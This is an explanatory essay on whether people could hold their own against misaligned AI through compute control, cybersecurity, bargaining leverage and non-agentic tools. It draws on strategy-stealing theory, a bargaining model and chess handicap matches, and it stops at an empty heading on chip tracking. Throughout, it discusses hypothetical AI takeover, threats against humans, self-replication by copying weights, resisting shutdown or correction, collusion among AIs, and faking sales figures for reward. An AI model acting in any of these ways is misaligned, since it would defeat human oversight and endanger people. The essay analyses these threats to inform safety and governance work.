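# Keeping up with misaligned AI through control of computing, cybersecurity and non-agentic tools

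## The question and where it comes from

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to reliably pursue what the people responsible for it want. If a sales manager asks an aligned system for higher sales, it raises them by means she would accept. A misaligned system pursues something else, and might, for instance, falsify the sales figures because good figures earned it a reward in training. It is unsettled whether developers can solve this problem for systems far more capable than people. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that an AI much stronger than people is likely to be misaligned, because people who cannot follow its reasoning would probably not learn what it is pursuing until they had deployed it. The paper also argues that misalignment and a vast gap in strength are not enough to guarantee a catastrophe.

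Even if nobody can align AI, people could therefore still have a strategy to avoid losing to it. They would begin with nearly all the chips, power plants, money and armed force. Each of these is a non-alignment advantage, meaning anything that helps people hold their own against misaligned AI without making the AI aligned. For example, a government can cut the electricity to a data center without knowing the goals of the AI running there. Could such advantages replace alignment, and if so, for how long?

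Much depends on whether the AI is an agent or a non-agentic tool. An agent pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions itself. To arrange a trip, for example, it searches for flights, compares them, pays, and rebooks if the airline cancels. A non-agentic tool answers, predicts or computes on request and takes no actions of its own, like a program that predicts the shape of a protein.

Compute is the processing power used for AI, measured in chips or arithmetic operations (FLOP). Training produces a model, and inference is running that model afterwards, which needs far fewer chips. The model is stored as a file of numbers called the model weights, so a thief who copies the file can run the model on some servers without training it. A training-compute threshold is a legal limit on the computation used to train one model, such as 10²⁷ operations. Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall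 in the compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability, and it allows more capable models to be trained within the limit. If the compute needed halved every year, a model that takes 4 × 10²⁷ operations to train today could be matched within the limit in two years.

### The strategy-stealing argument

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (September 2019), alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave the best-known argument that a head start in resources might be enough to keep up with misaligned AI. He imagines that misaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. People could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If each group gains influence as effectively as the AI, then by symmetry each should end up with as much influence as the AI, and people together should keep 99% of the total.

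The essay's title names a premise that its argument needs. For any strategy that a misaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people must have an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible when its owner can decide later what to do with it. Savings and unclaimed land are flexible, but a warehouse full of paperclips is not. Christiano cares about flexibility because people do not yet know what they want in the long run, whereas an AI with a fixed aim can start pursuing it at once. The word "stealing" comes from a style of proof in game theory. The premise requires only that a strategy of equal worth exists for people to use, not that they spy on the AI.

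For the symmetry step, Christiano relies on a theorem from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. Each of n players chooses an action, and the rules divide one unit of reward among them, giving player i a share sᵢ ≥ 0. The division may also depend on some fact x about the world that nobody knows in advance. The game is symmetric, meaning that if players trade actions, they trade shares too, and nothing else changes. Taylor shows that a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players, for a whole number k above 1, can secure at least (k − 1)/k of the reward in expectation, whatever x is, as long as it can respond to the other side's policy.

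To prove this, suppose the minority chooses its actions by some policy, possibly a random one. The majority splits into k − 1 groups, each the size of the minority, and any players left over do as they like. Each group draws its actions independently from the minority's policy. Because the game is symmetric, all k groups, including the minority, must expect the same share. The shares cannot add up to more than 1, so the minority expects at most 1/k. Setting k = 100 gives the 99% result. The groups need no coordination with one another beyond what the minority has within itself, which matters because a large coalition is easier to spy on than a small one.

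The guarantee is weaker for thin majorities. A commenter on Taylor's post pointed out that it changes in steps, and that in some symmetric games a coalition just short of two thirds of the players can get no more than half. The theorem also applies to the world only as far as the world resembles a symmetric game, as Taylor acknowledges. The right way to gain resources depends on an agent's situation, so people would have to copy the AI's way of turning its own situation into a plan, and Taylor does not find it obvious how to infer that from another agent's behavior. She calls the theorem good news if a large majority of powerful AI systems are aligned.

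Christiano's case for the premise is informal. Most ways of gathering resources look copyable, because a person or an aligned AI can take the same steps as a misaligned AI and send the money to a different bank account. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing*, an undated blog post, gives the example of a hedge fund that has a million dollars and mistakenly gives $100,000 of it to a competitor. The fund can split the remainder into nine funds of $100,000, run each as the competitor runs its own, and expect to keep 90% of the wealth. Other strategies are harder to copy. Christiano gives the example of a parliament with obscure rules, where a maneuver may favor one set of values and be useless to anyone with different ones. He concludes that the assumption "isn't really true" but is a good enough approximation to reason from, and he lists eleven ways it could fail.

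### What breaks when nobody has aligned AI

The first item on the list is the absence of aligned AI, which Christiano thinks is the most important failure. Suppose that every sufficiently smart AI ends up wanting to fill the universe with paperclips, the field's stock example of an aim that no person holds. An AI with that aim and 1% of the world's resources can gain an ally by building a smarter AI. If a group of people with another 1% buys the same chips and runs the same training, it also produces an ally for the paperclip AI. Building a really smart AI is therefore an excellent strategy for the paperclip AI but ruinous for everybody else. If people copied it with the other 99% of the world's resources, they would be left with nothing.

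The example is stark partly because it gives all smart AIs the same aim. If misaligned systems came out of training with different aims, a misaligned AI that trained a successor would face much the same risk as people do. But it could still start more copies of itself, which people can't do.

People may be unable to use a strategy even when it does not involve building smarter agents. *A Rough Perspective* describes two obstacles. People may not understand what the AI is doing, just as a fund may not know its competitor's methods. Or they may understand it but be unable to do it themselves, as with AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, which searches through far more continuations than a person can. According to the post, enough detail can make up for missing skill. For example, a fund with its competitor's source code and data could run the same trading model without engineers of its own. This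 gives some reason to care about AI tools that explain and calculate, since they might let people use part of a strategy whose full version requires an agent they cannot trust.

Three of Christiano's other failures matter especially without alignment. One is human fragility. People need to stay alive, but an AI that cares only about paperclips does not need them to, so it can threaten to release an engineered plague or wreck the ecosystems they depend on. People cannot make the same threat in return. Christiano adds that machines may also have a weakness people lack, because they rely on complex infrastructure of their own. He does not say which weakness is greater, and the answer probably changes as machines learn to look after themselves.

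Persuasion is a similar weakness. Christiano gives the example of an aligned AI that does "whatever Paul wants". An attacker could change what Paul wants instead of killing him. In a world without aligned AI, an attacker would likewise try to persuade the people who control the chips and the off switches. Those people could refuse to talk to anyone outside tightly controlled settings. Christiano thinks this would work, but that people may not be willing to accept it because it would cut them off from one another as well as from the AI.

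The third is recklessness. An actor that does not care whether the world is destroyed can use productive but dangerous methods that a cautious actor cannot copy. Christiano does not consider this a major concern, because causing extinction on purpose seems much easier than causing it by accident, so accidents add little to the danger. He acknowledges that this is true of present technology and could change. His argument is also less reassuring when some of the actors are capable, misaligned and possibly willing to cause extinction deliberately.

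### Stopping a minority instead of copying it

Near the end of the essay, Christiano briefly remarks that a large coalition of people can do more than copy others, because a majority can also stop a minority from doing something bad. If that is right, the lack of aligned AI may be less serious than it looks. People who cannot copy the strategy "build a very smart AI" might still be able to prevent others from carrying it out, or to shut down the resulting AI.

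The other theorem in Taylor's post provides a small formal parallel. It describes a symmetric game in which only players who choose the most popular action receive anything. A coalition with more than half the players can pick one of k actions at random and have all its members choose it. Outsiders guess right with probability 1/k, so for large k the majority takes nearly everything, far more than its proportional share. This result requires that the rules reward being in the majority and that the majority keep its choice secret from the minority. Taylor doubts that a large coalition could keep such a secret from a small one.

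At least one reader who accepted Christiano's argument for a world with aligned AI had trouble seeing how people would come to hold 99% of resources in the scenario people actually worry about, where developers fail to solve alignment and deploy the systems anyway. The reader expected misaligned AI to end up with most of the resources in that case. The 99% starting point seemed plausible to this reader mainly where alignment mostly works, progress is gradual, and a few misaligned systems appear by accident or through malice.

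Christiano's later work gives this doubt some support. *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (Christiano, 2023) describes a future in which AI systems run warehouses, factories and data centers, write most code, make most trades and would fight any war. People find this world hard to follow, so AI systems also do most of the monitoring of other AI systems. If all of them wanted to disempower humanity at that point, Christiano thinks they would quite likely succeed. By contrast, he thought that if every deep-learning system had turned on people on the day of the talk, in February 2023, "we'd probably be OK", though he called even this not totally obvious. In the future he describes, AI doesn't need to seize resources, because people hand them over to systems they find useful. Legal ownership of a factory then doesn't help people much if only the AI knows how to run it.

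So the 99% is something people would have to keep, and the proposals for keeping it rest on a handful of advantages.

Training and running advanced AI takes specialized chips that people own and could count, license or switch off. Control of these chips is the advantage over misaligned AI that regulators can most easily write into law, but even supporters of compute rules expect it to fade. In *How can we ensure AI safety going forward?*, Aguirre warns that such rules "won't work forever", because falling costs and better hardware will make it hard to distinguish, by compute, ordinary tool development from work that could produce far more general systems.

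Cybersecurity can protect model weights from theft and protect the computers that a misaligned system might break into. The particular worry is self-replication, in which an AI system copies itself to new machines and runs there without human help. If a system finds a poorly protected server, sends its weights there and starts a second copy, its owner's control over the first machine loses most of its value.

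If non-agentic tools, which take no actions, can give people scientific predictions, code checks or battle plans, people may be able to do much of what an agent would do for them, with less to fear from an AI's aims.

**Physical infrastructure.** AI needs electricity, spare parts and people to install them. This gives people leverage, meaning things they can withhold from an AI or losses they can impose on it. For example, technicians could refuse to replace failed chips, or people could attack the data center. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, uses a bargaining model to argue that neither kind of leverage lasts as AI grows more capable, so mutual need is no substitute for alignment. AI would stop depending on people altogether if it became self-sufficient, meaning that AI and machines could maintain and expand themselves without people, with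 robots mining the ore, building the chips and repairing the power lines.

All the other advantages lead up to the power to switch systems off, which is easy to overrate. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast, a company discovers that its most capable model is misaligned and shuts it down. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*, a scenario from January 2026, starts from the idea that such a capable model might not "go down without a fight".

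People disagree widely about whether all this could be enough. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* includes "Humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence" in a list of deliberately unhedged claims. In the comments, the author narrows the claim considerably, saying that a good outcome is not guaranteed and that the argument is about a case in which the unaligned systems are completely dominated. This is close to Christiano's remark about majorities, and it leaves open how anyone would achieve that domination.

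On the other side, *Precedents for the Unprecedented* cites the battle of Hastings. In 1066 a few thousand Norman and allied troops defeated an army from a much larger kingdom that was poorly adapted to their way of fighting. They then rebuilt landholding, law and church offices so that power ran through their own networks. The case shows that a side with more resources can lose to one with better methods, but it is weaker evidence of how often that happens, since the essay chose it to illustrate the point. Also, unlike the Normans, who did not depend on the English for their horses, an AI system would be running on its opponents' hardware, at least at first.

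### Three meanings of "remain competitive"

Writers on this subject often say that people must "remain competitive" with AI. They mean at least three different things by it, and an advantage that helps with one may not help with another.

The most basic standard for keeping up with misaligned AI is that people would not lose an open conflict with it. *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* places the danger point at the moment when AI models could defeat all of humanity combined if they tried. People could be poorer than the machines and slower at everything, and still meet the standard if they could reliably cut the power.

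A more demanding standard is to keep most of the influence over the future, which is what Christiano's 99% measures. People can fail it without any conflict. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a report for the research organization RAND, discusses theories on which human decision-making can erode past a threshold, after which people may no longer have the skills, institutions and political standing they would need to take decisions back. For example, a parliament that has approved every recommendation of its AI advisers for thirty years may no longer know how to refuse one, even though nobody has overpowered it. Growth also matters, because an AI whose resources multiply faster than people's will eventually hold most of the total, however small its initial share.

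The last meaning of "keeping up" is matching the commercial and military output of those who do use misaligned agents. Suppose a shipping company restricts itself to non-agentic tools while its rival lets agents run the whole fleet. If the agents do the work for half the cost, the careful company loses its customers long before anybody discovers the agents' goals. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* describes technical safety research as work to make the good uses of AI as profitable as the bad ones, so that people who would rather behave well can afford to.

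In practice, a policy can meet some of these standards but not others. A well-enforced worldwide ban on advanced agents might protect people from being overpowered and preserve their influence. Tools would still be less productive than agents, but under such a ban this would not matter, because no rival could legally do better. Without the ban, lower productivity leads to the other losses, because cautious people lose ground to rivals who hand more and more decisions to systems that nobody controls. How much productivity people can safely give up therefore depends on how well they can restrain everybody else.

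### Alignment that comes late and alignment that never comes

The claim that nobody can make AI share human aims can mean that nobody can do it yet, or that nobody ever will. Temporary advantages are worth much more in the first case. If researchers need another fifteen years to find a solution, controlling the chip supply for twenty gives them enough time. If there is no solution, the same control only delays the problem, and people need either a lasting advantage or a permanent decision not to build the AI systems in question.

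Nobody has settled whether alignment is possible. In a forum thread titled *What would we do if alignment were futile?*, one participant suggested that humans show something like alignment, since people often choose not to take heroin although it would feel good. Another replied that this shows only a mind protecting its existing goals, which any sufficiently powerful AI would do, aligned or not. The reply seems correct, but it doesn't settle whether alignment is possible. Another comment argued that success always looks unlikely when it depends on inventions nobody has made, and that ten years earlier the writer would have given SpaceX's Starship rocket about a 2% chance of existing. That is a fair warning against despair, but it gives no reason to think that a way to align AI will be invented.

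*Given we're not on track to control fully autonomous systems* raises the possibility of hard limits on how far people can ever control fully autonomous systems. Proposals for what to do often assume, without saying so, that there are no such limits. One answer in the discussion is to delay the development of highly general AI through regulation and international agreements, and to use the time to make people smarter with technology or genetic engineering. The writer suggests this in case the problem is too difficult "for humanity right now". If there is a hard limit, the delay would help only by giving people more time to discover it.

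## How large a human advantage must be

### Growth

A head start in resources is temporary if the other side's resources grow faster. Suppose people hold 99% of the world's resources and double them every year, while a misaligned AI holds the other 1% and doubles its resources every four months. If the AI starts with 1 unit, then after t years it has 2³ᵗ units and people have 99 × 2ᵗ. These are equal when 2²ᵗ = 99, so t = ½ log₂ 99, or about 3.3 years. By then people's resources have grown about tenfold and the AI's nearly a thousandfold. A year later people hold a fifth of the total, and a year after that about 6%.

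A much larger head start delays the AI surprisingly little. If people began with a hundred times as much wealth, or 9,900 units to the AI's one, the AI would catch up after 6.6 years, only 3.3 years later than before. In general, a head start of R to 1 lasts (log₂ R)/d years, where d is the number of extra doublings the AI achieves each year. In the example, d is 2. If people slowed the AI to one doubling every six months, d would fall to 1 and the AI would need 6.6 years to overcome the original head start of 99 to 1, so this modest slowdown would delay it as much as a hundredfold increase in people's starting wealth.

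The rates are illustrative, and nobody knows how fast a misaligned AI would multiply its resources. An AI that had to buy chips and wait for new power plants could hardly double its resources every four months for years. People's resources might also grow faster than in the example if they had AI tools they could trust. The strategy-stealing assumption implies that people can match the AI's growth rate, in which case d is zero and the AI never catches up.

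The result also disappears if people can cap the AI's growth. The ratio stays at 99 to 1 if they limit the AI to one doubling a year, and the AI's share roughly halves every year if they limit it to a fixed stock of chips and power. But the cap has to cover every copy, because at the original rates, a copy that escaped with a millionth of what people own would catch up with them in about ten years.

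### What an AI would concede in a bargain

People who owned only a small part of the world could still live well if the AI needed something from them or had reason to fear them. Mohseni's bargaining model gives a way to calculate how much need or fear would be enough. In the model, people and the AI divide one unit of resources, and neither side accepts less than it would get if bargaining failed. But people could lose land, energy or a war if bargaining failed, so a deal they accept may still leave them worse off than before AI. Mohseni therefore asks when a deal leaves people at least as well off as before AI existed.

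The answer depends on three quantities.

- The AI's independence, θ, is the fraction of its productivity that it keeps if people stop supplying labor, institutions and infrastructure. At θ = 0 it produces nothing without them, and at θ = 1 it does not need them. Its dependence on people is 1 − θ.
- The cost people can impose, γ, is the output the AI loses if bargaining fails, as a fraction of what it could produce with all the resources and full cooperation.
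- The share people need, x_h, is the share of resources that makes them as well off as before AI.

People can be as well off as they were before AI with only part of the world's resources, because AI makes resources more productive in human hands. In Mohseni's computations, a share x of resources gives people a welfare of 1 − e^(−sx), where s is their productivity. Before AI, people had everything (x = 1) at a productivity of 1. The share x_h that gives them the same welfare with AI satisfies s × x_h = 1, so x_h = 1/s. If AI makes people four times as productive, they need a quarter of the resources.

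An AI that does not care about people will then agree to a deal that leaves them as well off as before only if

x_h < (1 − θ) + γ.

The share people need must be smaller than the AI's dependence plus the cost they can impose. Suppose an AI could produce 100 units with all the resources and full human cooperation, and 90 without people. If people could also destroy 20 units' worth of output, a breakdown would leave the AI with 70. It therefore prefers any deal that leaves it more than 70, and will give up to 30% of the resources to get one. People need 25%, so an acceptable deal exists. (While the AI still depends on people, their share must also be large enough to keep their labor and infrastructure going.)

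Now suppose the AI learns to do without people. It can produce 100 alone, so in a breakdown it loses only the 20 that people can destroy, and it will concede at most 20%, which is too little. With θ = 1, the condition becomes x_h < γ, so people must be able to destroy more than a quarter of what the AI could make.

A threat of fixed size also weakens as the AI's output grows. Suppose people can always destroy 50 units, perhaps by cutting power lines that the AI cannot quickly repair. If the AI could produce 100 units, that is half its output, which is more than enough. At 200 units it is exactly a quarter, which is no longer enough, and at 1,000 it is 5%. To keep their position, people would have to find ways of doing damage that grow as fast as the AI's output.

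In the model, the one way to avoid this problem is for human productivity to rise along with the AI's output, so that the share of resources people need also shrinks. For example, if output starts at 100 units and productivity at 4, and both grow tenfold, people need only 2.5% of the resources and can still threaten 5%. Mohseni doubts that this can continue indefinitely, because people need land, food and energy, and technology can reduce how much they need only up to a point.

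If the condition holds, a good enough deal exists, but people may not get it. The AI may be more patient than people, act faster or commit itself more convincingly, all of which count as bargaining power in the model. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power gives people only enough to keep them working or what they would have had without a deal, whichever is more. Mohseni gives an example in which the AI's capability, independence and bargaining power rise together and people need a third of the resources. A satisfactory deal remains possible until the AI's independence reaches about 0.67, but people stop getting one at about 0.34, when the AI still relies on them for most of its productivity.

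The same gap appeared when Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of parameters, with the cost that people can impose set to zero. An acceptable deal existed in 62% of the combinations, but people ended up better off than before AI in only 37% of the combinations if the AI was not aligned at all. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose and are not probabilities. But they suggest that anyone who checks only whether the AI still needs people will be too optimistic.

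An AI that shares resources only because people could hurt it would do better if they were gone. So even when the threat is large enough to make it share, it has a reason to take away people's means of hurting it.

### How much alignment would make up for lost leverage

If the AI needs nothing from people and they cannot hurt it, only its concern for them can protect them. The model represents this concern as a number α, the weight the AI puts on human welfare relative to its own goal. α ranges from 0, where the AI is indifferent to people, to 1, where it cares only about their welfare.

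Let κ be the AI's capability, meaning its output per unit of resources, and let b_H be people's welfare before AI, which is 1 − 1/e or about 0.632. To leave people the share they need, the AI gives up κ × x_h of its own output and gains b_H in human welfare. It will accept this only if the gain, weighted by α, exceeds the loss, weighted by 1 − α. The alignment required is therefore at least

κx_h / (κx_h + b_H).

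If people need a quarter of the resources, the bound is about 0.28 at capability 1 and about 0.98 at capability 100. A stronger AI can do more with the same land and electricity, so it must care more about people to leave those resources to them. Mohseni acknowledges that the exact figures depend on the units used for the two payoffs, and he relies only on the trend toward 1.

If alignment proved too difficult, people could get it partly right and rely on their other advantages for a while, since leverage and partial alignment both push the AI toward a better deal. But as their leverage fades, the AI has to be more closely aligned to make up for it, and once they have no leverage left, its alignment has to be nearly perfect.

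### Who holds the leverage

In the model so far, humanity negotiates as one party. Suppose an AI needs transformers for its power supply and ten countries can make them equally well. One country demands a quarter of the AI's resources for them. A second offers the same transformers for slightly less, a third undercuts the second, and the price falls until the supplier is no better off than it would be without a deal. This happens however badly the AI needs transformers. Leverage belongs to whoever controls a chokepoint, an input that the AI cannot get from anyone else. The ten countries would have that leverage only if they sold as a bloc.

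Bargaining with an AI requires more coordination among people than the strategy-stealing argument does, because in that argument many separate groups can each copy the AI's strategy without consulting one another. If people own 99% of resources but compete to sell them, their share may give them almost no leverage in a bargain.

A chokepoint controlled by a few people also mainly protects those people. Mohseni computes an example in which 5% of the population controls what the AI depends on, such as the supply chain for computing. Even if the AI has no alignment at all, this group stays better off than before AI until the AI's independence reaches 0.92. For everyone else to stay better off than before AI, the AI needs an alignment of 0.81 when its independence is only 0.5, and 0.96 when its independence is 0.9.

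The gap in this example comes from two further assumptions, that ordinary people have less bargaining power than the elite and more to lose in a conflict. If ordinary people matched the elite on both, they would need no alignment at an independence of 0.5. The assumptions seem reasonable, since a billion people who can replace one another at work are in a poor position to bargain. If the assumptions hold, a government that controls the chips could keep itself safe from misaligned AI for years without protecting anyone else. Whether it shared that safety would depend on how it treated people who had nothing to withhold from it.

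### Testing the assumptions

The claim that the required alignment approaches 1 depends on the AI having what Mohseni calls insatiable goals. As the AI becomes more capable, the value it gets from one more unit of resources must grow without limit relative to the value people would get from that unit. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible has such a goal, but one that wants a single excellent paperclip factory does not, and it might lose little by leaving the rest of the world alone.

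Mohseni solved the model with and without the premise that AIs have insatiable goals. For AIs that were highly independent, strong in bargaining and very damaging for people to fight, the median alignment required was 0.984 with insatiable goals and 0.511 without them. The difference matters a lot to a developer who can align AI moderately well. It matters less if nobody can align AI at all, because people could not count on reaching 0.511 either. The premise also makes no difference to what people can get through trade alone, which protected them in 37% of cases either way.

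For people who haven't aligned AI, a more important assumption is that AI depends less on them as it becomes more capable. Mohseni acknowledges that the model doesn't show this. New kinds of work for people might keep appearing. Noah Smith, an economics writer whom Mohseni discusses, argues that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better at everything, because the supply of AI is limited and its owners would use it where it helps most. This is comparative advantage. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still employs one, because an hour she spends typing is an hour she can't spend on surgery.

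In the model, comparative advantage means that people add something to the AI's output, so θ is below 1. But what they add must be worth more than the share they need. If people contribute 5% of output and need 25% of the resources to live as well as before, trade will not maintain their standard of living. Smith notes an exception to his own argument, which is that if energy can be turned into computing power, starving people to run more AI might be advantageous. How soon AI could do without people depends more on chips, power and robots than on bargaining theory.

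The model also treats the AI as a single party. Rival AIs would bid against one another for human help, and Mohseni finds that this competition raises people's share until the winning AI gains nothing from their help. People then receive the full value of that help, 1 − θ. Competition therefore protects people from a bad bargain while AI still depends on them, but it does nothing once θ reaches 1, because their help is then worth nothing to the AIs.

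This leaves out the possibility that rival AIs with different goals might hurt each other. People could then offer to support one AI against another, which would let them threaten more damage than they could do alone. A model with only one AI cannot show how much this would help people. It would help very little if the AIs found it easier to agree with each other than with people.

### Would an AI that does not need people leave them alone?

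When people lose leverage over an AI, it loses reasons to treat them well, but Barnett (2024), in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, points out that it may also lose reasons to treat them badly. As people lose influence over the world, it becomes easier to harm them, but also "less important to do so". He compares people without influence to hunter-gatherers, who almost never get in the way of anyone's plans today. If hunter-gatherers ran the world's major governments, people who disliked their policies would have a reason to fight them.

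Barnett expects the objection that AIs could treat people as people treat wild animals when they clear forests, without caring whether the animals are a threat. He argues that people might fare better than the animals for several reasons. People can negotiate, trade and keep agreements, which makes them easier to accommodate. AIs might also want a norm against harming the less capable, since each could one day face a more capable successor. And people might enhance their own abilities with technology. He proposes letting AIs own property and make contracts, so that even a paperclip maximizer at about human level would do better by buying paperclips than by stealing them and risking deactivation.

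Mohseni accepts part of this. If an AI can get all it wants without taking anything people have, people keep what they had before AI even when bargaining fails. But this holds only if the AI has no use for what people own. Even an AI that isn't hostile could leave people with less if it can pay more than they can for land, energy and materials. Hunter-gatherers are not a reassuring example, since they lost most of their land to farmers who wanted it. Mohseni gives another example, the horses and mules of the United States, whose numbers fell by more than half after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

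Barnett also thinks that people would end up no worse off than if AI had never existed, because AIs would add so much to the economy that even a poor deal could pay for a comfortable retirement. He acknowledges that he has not fully defended this. In Mohseni's model, growth alone doesn't guarantee it. A larger economy makes people cheaper to support, but an AI that doesn't need, fear or care about them still loses something, however little, by supporting them. Property law wouldn't obviously protect people either. An AI would respect their rights as long as it gained more from continued trade than from breaking the rules, but it would stop gaining from trade with people once it no longer depended on them. For the law to bind it after that, someone would have to enforce it, and people would be relying on the enforcer's goodwill.

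Mohseni agrees with Barnett that an AI with limited goals could easily satisfy people who care only about consumption. If people also value the power to correct the AI, limited goals no longer guarantee that it will satisfy them, because correction might stop it from achieving those goals. In an extension of the model, suppose people put half of their total weight on this power and would certainly use it if they had full control. An AI that would otherwise achieve its goal completely must then have an alignment of at least two thirds to accept correction. The required alignment rises with the likelihood that people will use their control to change the AI, so effective oversight is harder for it to accept than oversight that rarely leads to changes.

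Barnett cites a standard result from the study of war, that rational opponents can usually find a settlement they both prefer to fighting. In the discussion of Barnett's post, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replies that this settlement may be extortion. As war becomes less risky for the AIs and people have less to offer, the settlements that both sides prefer to war get worse for people. In the extreme case, the AIs offer people a painless death in return for not resisting. This fits Mohseni's distinction between what people had before AI and what they would have if bargaining failed, since a deal can be better than the second and still be a disaster compared with the first.

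Another commenter finds it more plausible than Barnett does that AIs would collude to disempower humanity. He attributes the disagreement mainly to Barnett's expectation that capabilities will grow gradually and spread across many systems. If Barnett is right, AIs will need laws for a long time to protect them from one another, and the same laws may protect people too. People would keep this advantage only until AIs could arrange to protect themselves and leave people out.

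### Chess with a piece missing

Chess can be used to measure how far skill makes up for a lack of resources. Leela Chess Zero is a free chess program far stronger than any person, and its developers have trained versions that start the game with one or more pieces missing. The handicap is known exactly, and strong players have tried many times to keep the advantage it gives them.

Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) values a knight at 3 points and a queen at 9, and equates each point of material with about 70 Elo. Elo is the chess rating scale, on which a player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 76%. By this estimate, an extra knight is worth about 210 Elo.

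The head start that people need against a chess program has changed quickly. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports two fast matches in which a grandmaster (the highest title in chess) started a knight ahead of the program. In March 2024 David Navara won six games, drew two and lost two. In December Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost identical, won one, drew seven and lost six. Between the matches the developers had replaced the program's regular network with one trained specifically for games played at a handicap. A knight was enough in March but not nine months later, although the program would have looked the same to its opponent.

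Players' results also depend heavily on how long they have to think. In January 2025 Joel Benjamin, a former United States champion, played eight games against the program with an extra knight. He had an hour on his clock plus 30 seconds a move, while the program replied in a second or two. Blass (2025), in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, quotes the final score as two wins for Benjamin, one loss and five draws. The next day Fabiano Caruana, then ranked second in the world, also played with an extra knight, but with three minutes on his clock plus two seconds a move. He lost by 8.5 points to 0.5, according to Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who works on the versions of the program that play with a handicap.

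Results with an extra rook are similar. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) compares blitz games, mostly at three minutes a side, with a tournament in which people had 90 minutes and the program still moved at blitz speed. In blitz, grandmasters from the world's top 50 won 9 games, drew 11 and lost 39. The Jerusalem players were much weaker, with an average rating of 2166, and in 31 games with an extra rook they won 5, drew 8 and lost 18. Kaufman, who wrote the analysis, puts the difference between the two time limits at about 600 Elo. At the exchange rate of 70 points, the added time was worth nearly as much as an extra queen. The conversion is rough because the two figures come from different conditions, but it suggests that a side with better resources and slower minds should care a great deal about how much time it has to think.

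The Jerusalem games also show how carefully people have to play to keep their starting advantage. Nobody won with an accuracy below 97%, as measured by another chess program, and some players lost with an accuracy of 90% to 92%. The program usually won by keeping the position complicated until its opponent overlooked something and then made further small errors, and rarely through an obvious blunder. A participant in the forum thread *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* describes the program as tuned to find the "trickiest" move instead of the strongest one. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* compares the feeling of playing against it to playing while tired.

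A large enough advantage still wins. In early 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong player to finish ahead in a series of blitz games in which the program gave up its queen in return for one knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that several grandmasters failed before Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, won by 20 points to 14. Human players need a smaller advantage when they have more time. After the Jerusalem event Kaufman estimated that a grandmaster rated about 2600 would break even with an extra knight at the slowest time limits, and the very best players are rated well above that. Blass (2025) reports in an October thread that the developers still expected the program to lose to top players under those conditions, although they thought it would one day beat them while playing without one of its rooks.

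Chess has fixed rules, which limits what the results can show about a contest with misaligned AI. Some of the rules favor people. Both sides see the whole board, so the program cannot hide a piece or prepare an attack out of sight. It cannot build new pieces except by promoting a pawn, whereas the growth calculation depends entirely on what the weaker side can build. It also has to wait its turn, however fast it computes.

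The rules also favor people by letting them start again. Xiong had a losing record on his first day, but practice against the program helped him. *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy* goes back to an opening line that it describes as 250 years old. People can study a program that will play the same way the next day, and they lose only an evening if it beats them. They might not get a second chance after a first serious conflict with misaligned AI.

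In other ways, the rules of chess are harder on people than the conditions of a real conflict with AI would be. Players won Kaufman's $300 only if they finished ahead, but participants found it fairly easy to draw, because the program usually allows a repetition of moves when it is far behind. A draw would be enough for people who only want to avoid being overpowered. People might also be able to avoid the contest altogether. The rules of chess don't let Benjamin switch off the computer when his position gets worse, but outside chess he would try that first, and it would work for as long as people controlled the chips on which the AI ran.

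## Keeping AI chips and training runs under human control

### Why chips are the easiest input to control

Developers need chips, algorithms, data and skilled people to build advanced AI. Anyone with access to algorithms and data can copy them, and researchers can take their knowledge to another country. But chips are physical objects that few companies can make, so a government can count them, inspect them and switch them off.

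*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes how few companies the AI chip supply chain depends on. The American company Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and probably only two or three plants can run the process used to make most AI chips. These plants print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Two or three companies dominate the market for the fast memory that AI chips need. China is developing its own supply chain, which already produces some notable AI chips.

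Finished chips are also concentrated. Peter Barnett (2026) reports in *The Closing Window* that most AI chips are in American data centers, and that relatively few large sites hold most of the world's AI computing power. Large sites are hard to hide. Nvidia's H100, a chip commonly used as a unit of computing power, draws 700 watts, so a site with 100,000 of them needs at least 70 megawatts, and its power lines and cooling equipment are visible to satellites. Sixteen H100s, however, need only about 11 kilowatts and could be hidden in a back room.

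*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the stock of chips grows 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. At that rate about 70% of the stock is less than a year old, so a government that tracked every new chip from today would cover most of the stock within a year. The remainder could still be dangerous. If the world had ten million chips and inspectors found 99% of them, the missing 100,000 would be enough to train a leading model, which according to Barnett may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips. Scher and colleagues want governments to find existing chips as well, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total.

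### Tracking new chips and finding old ones

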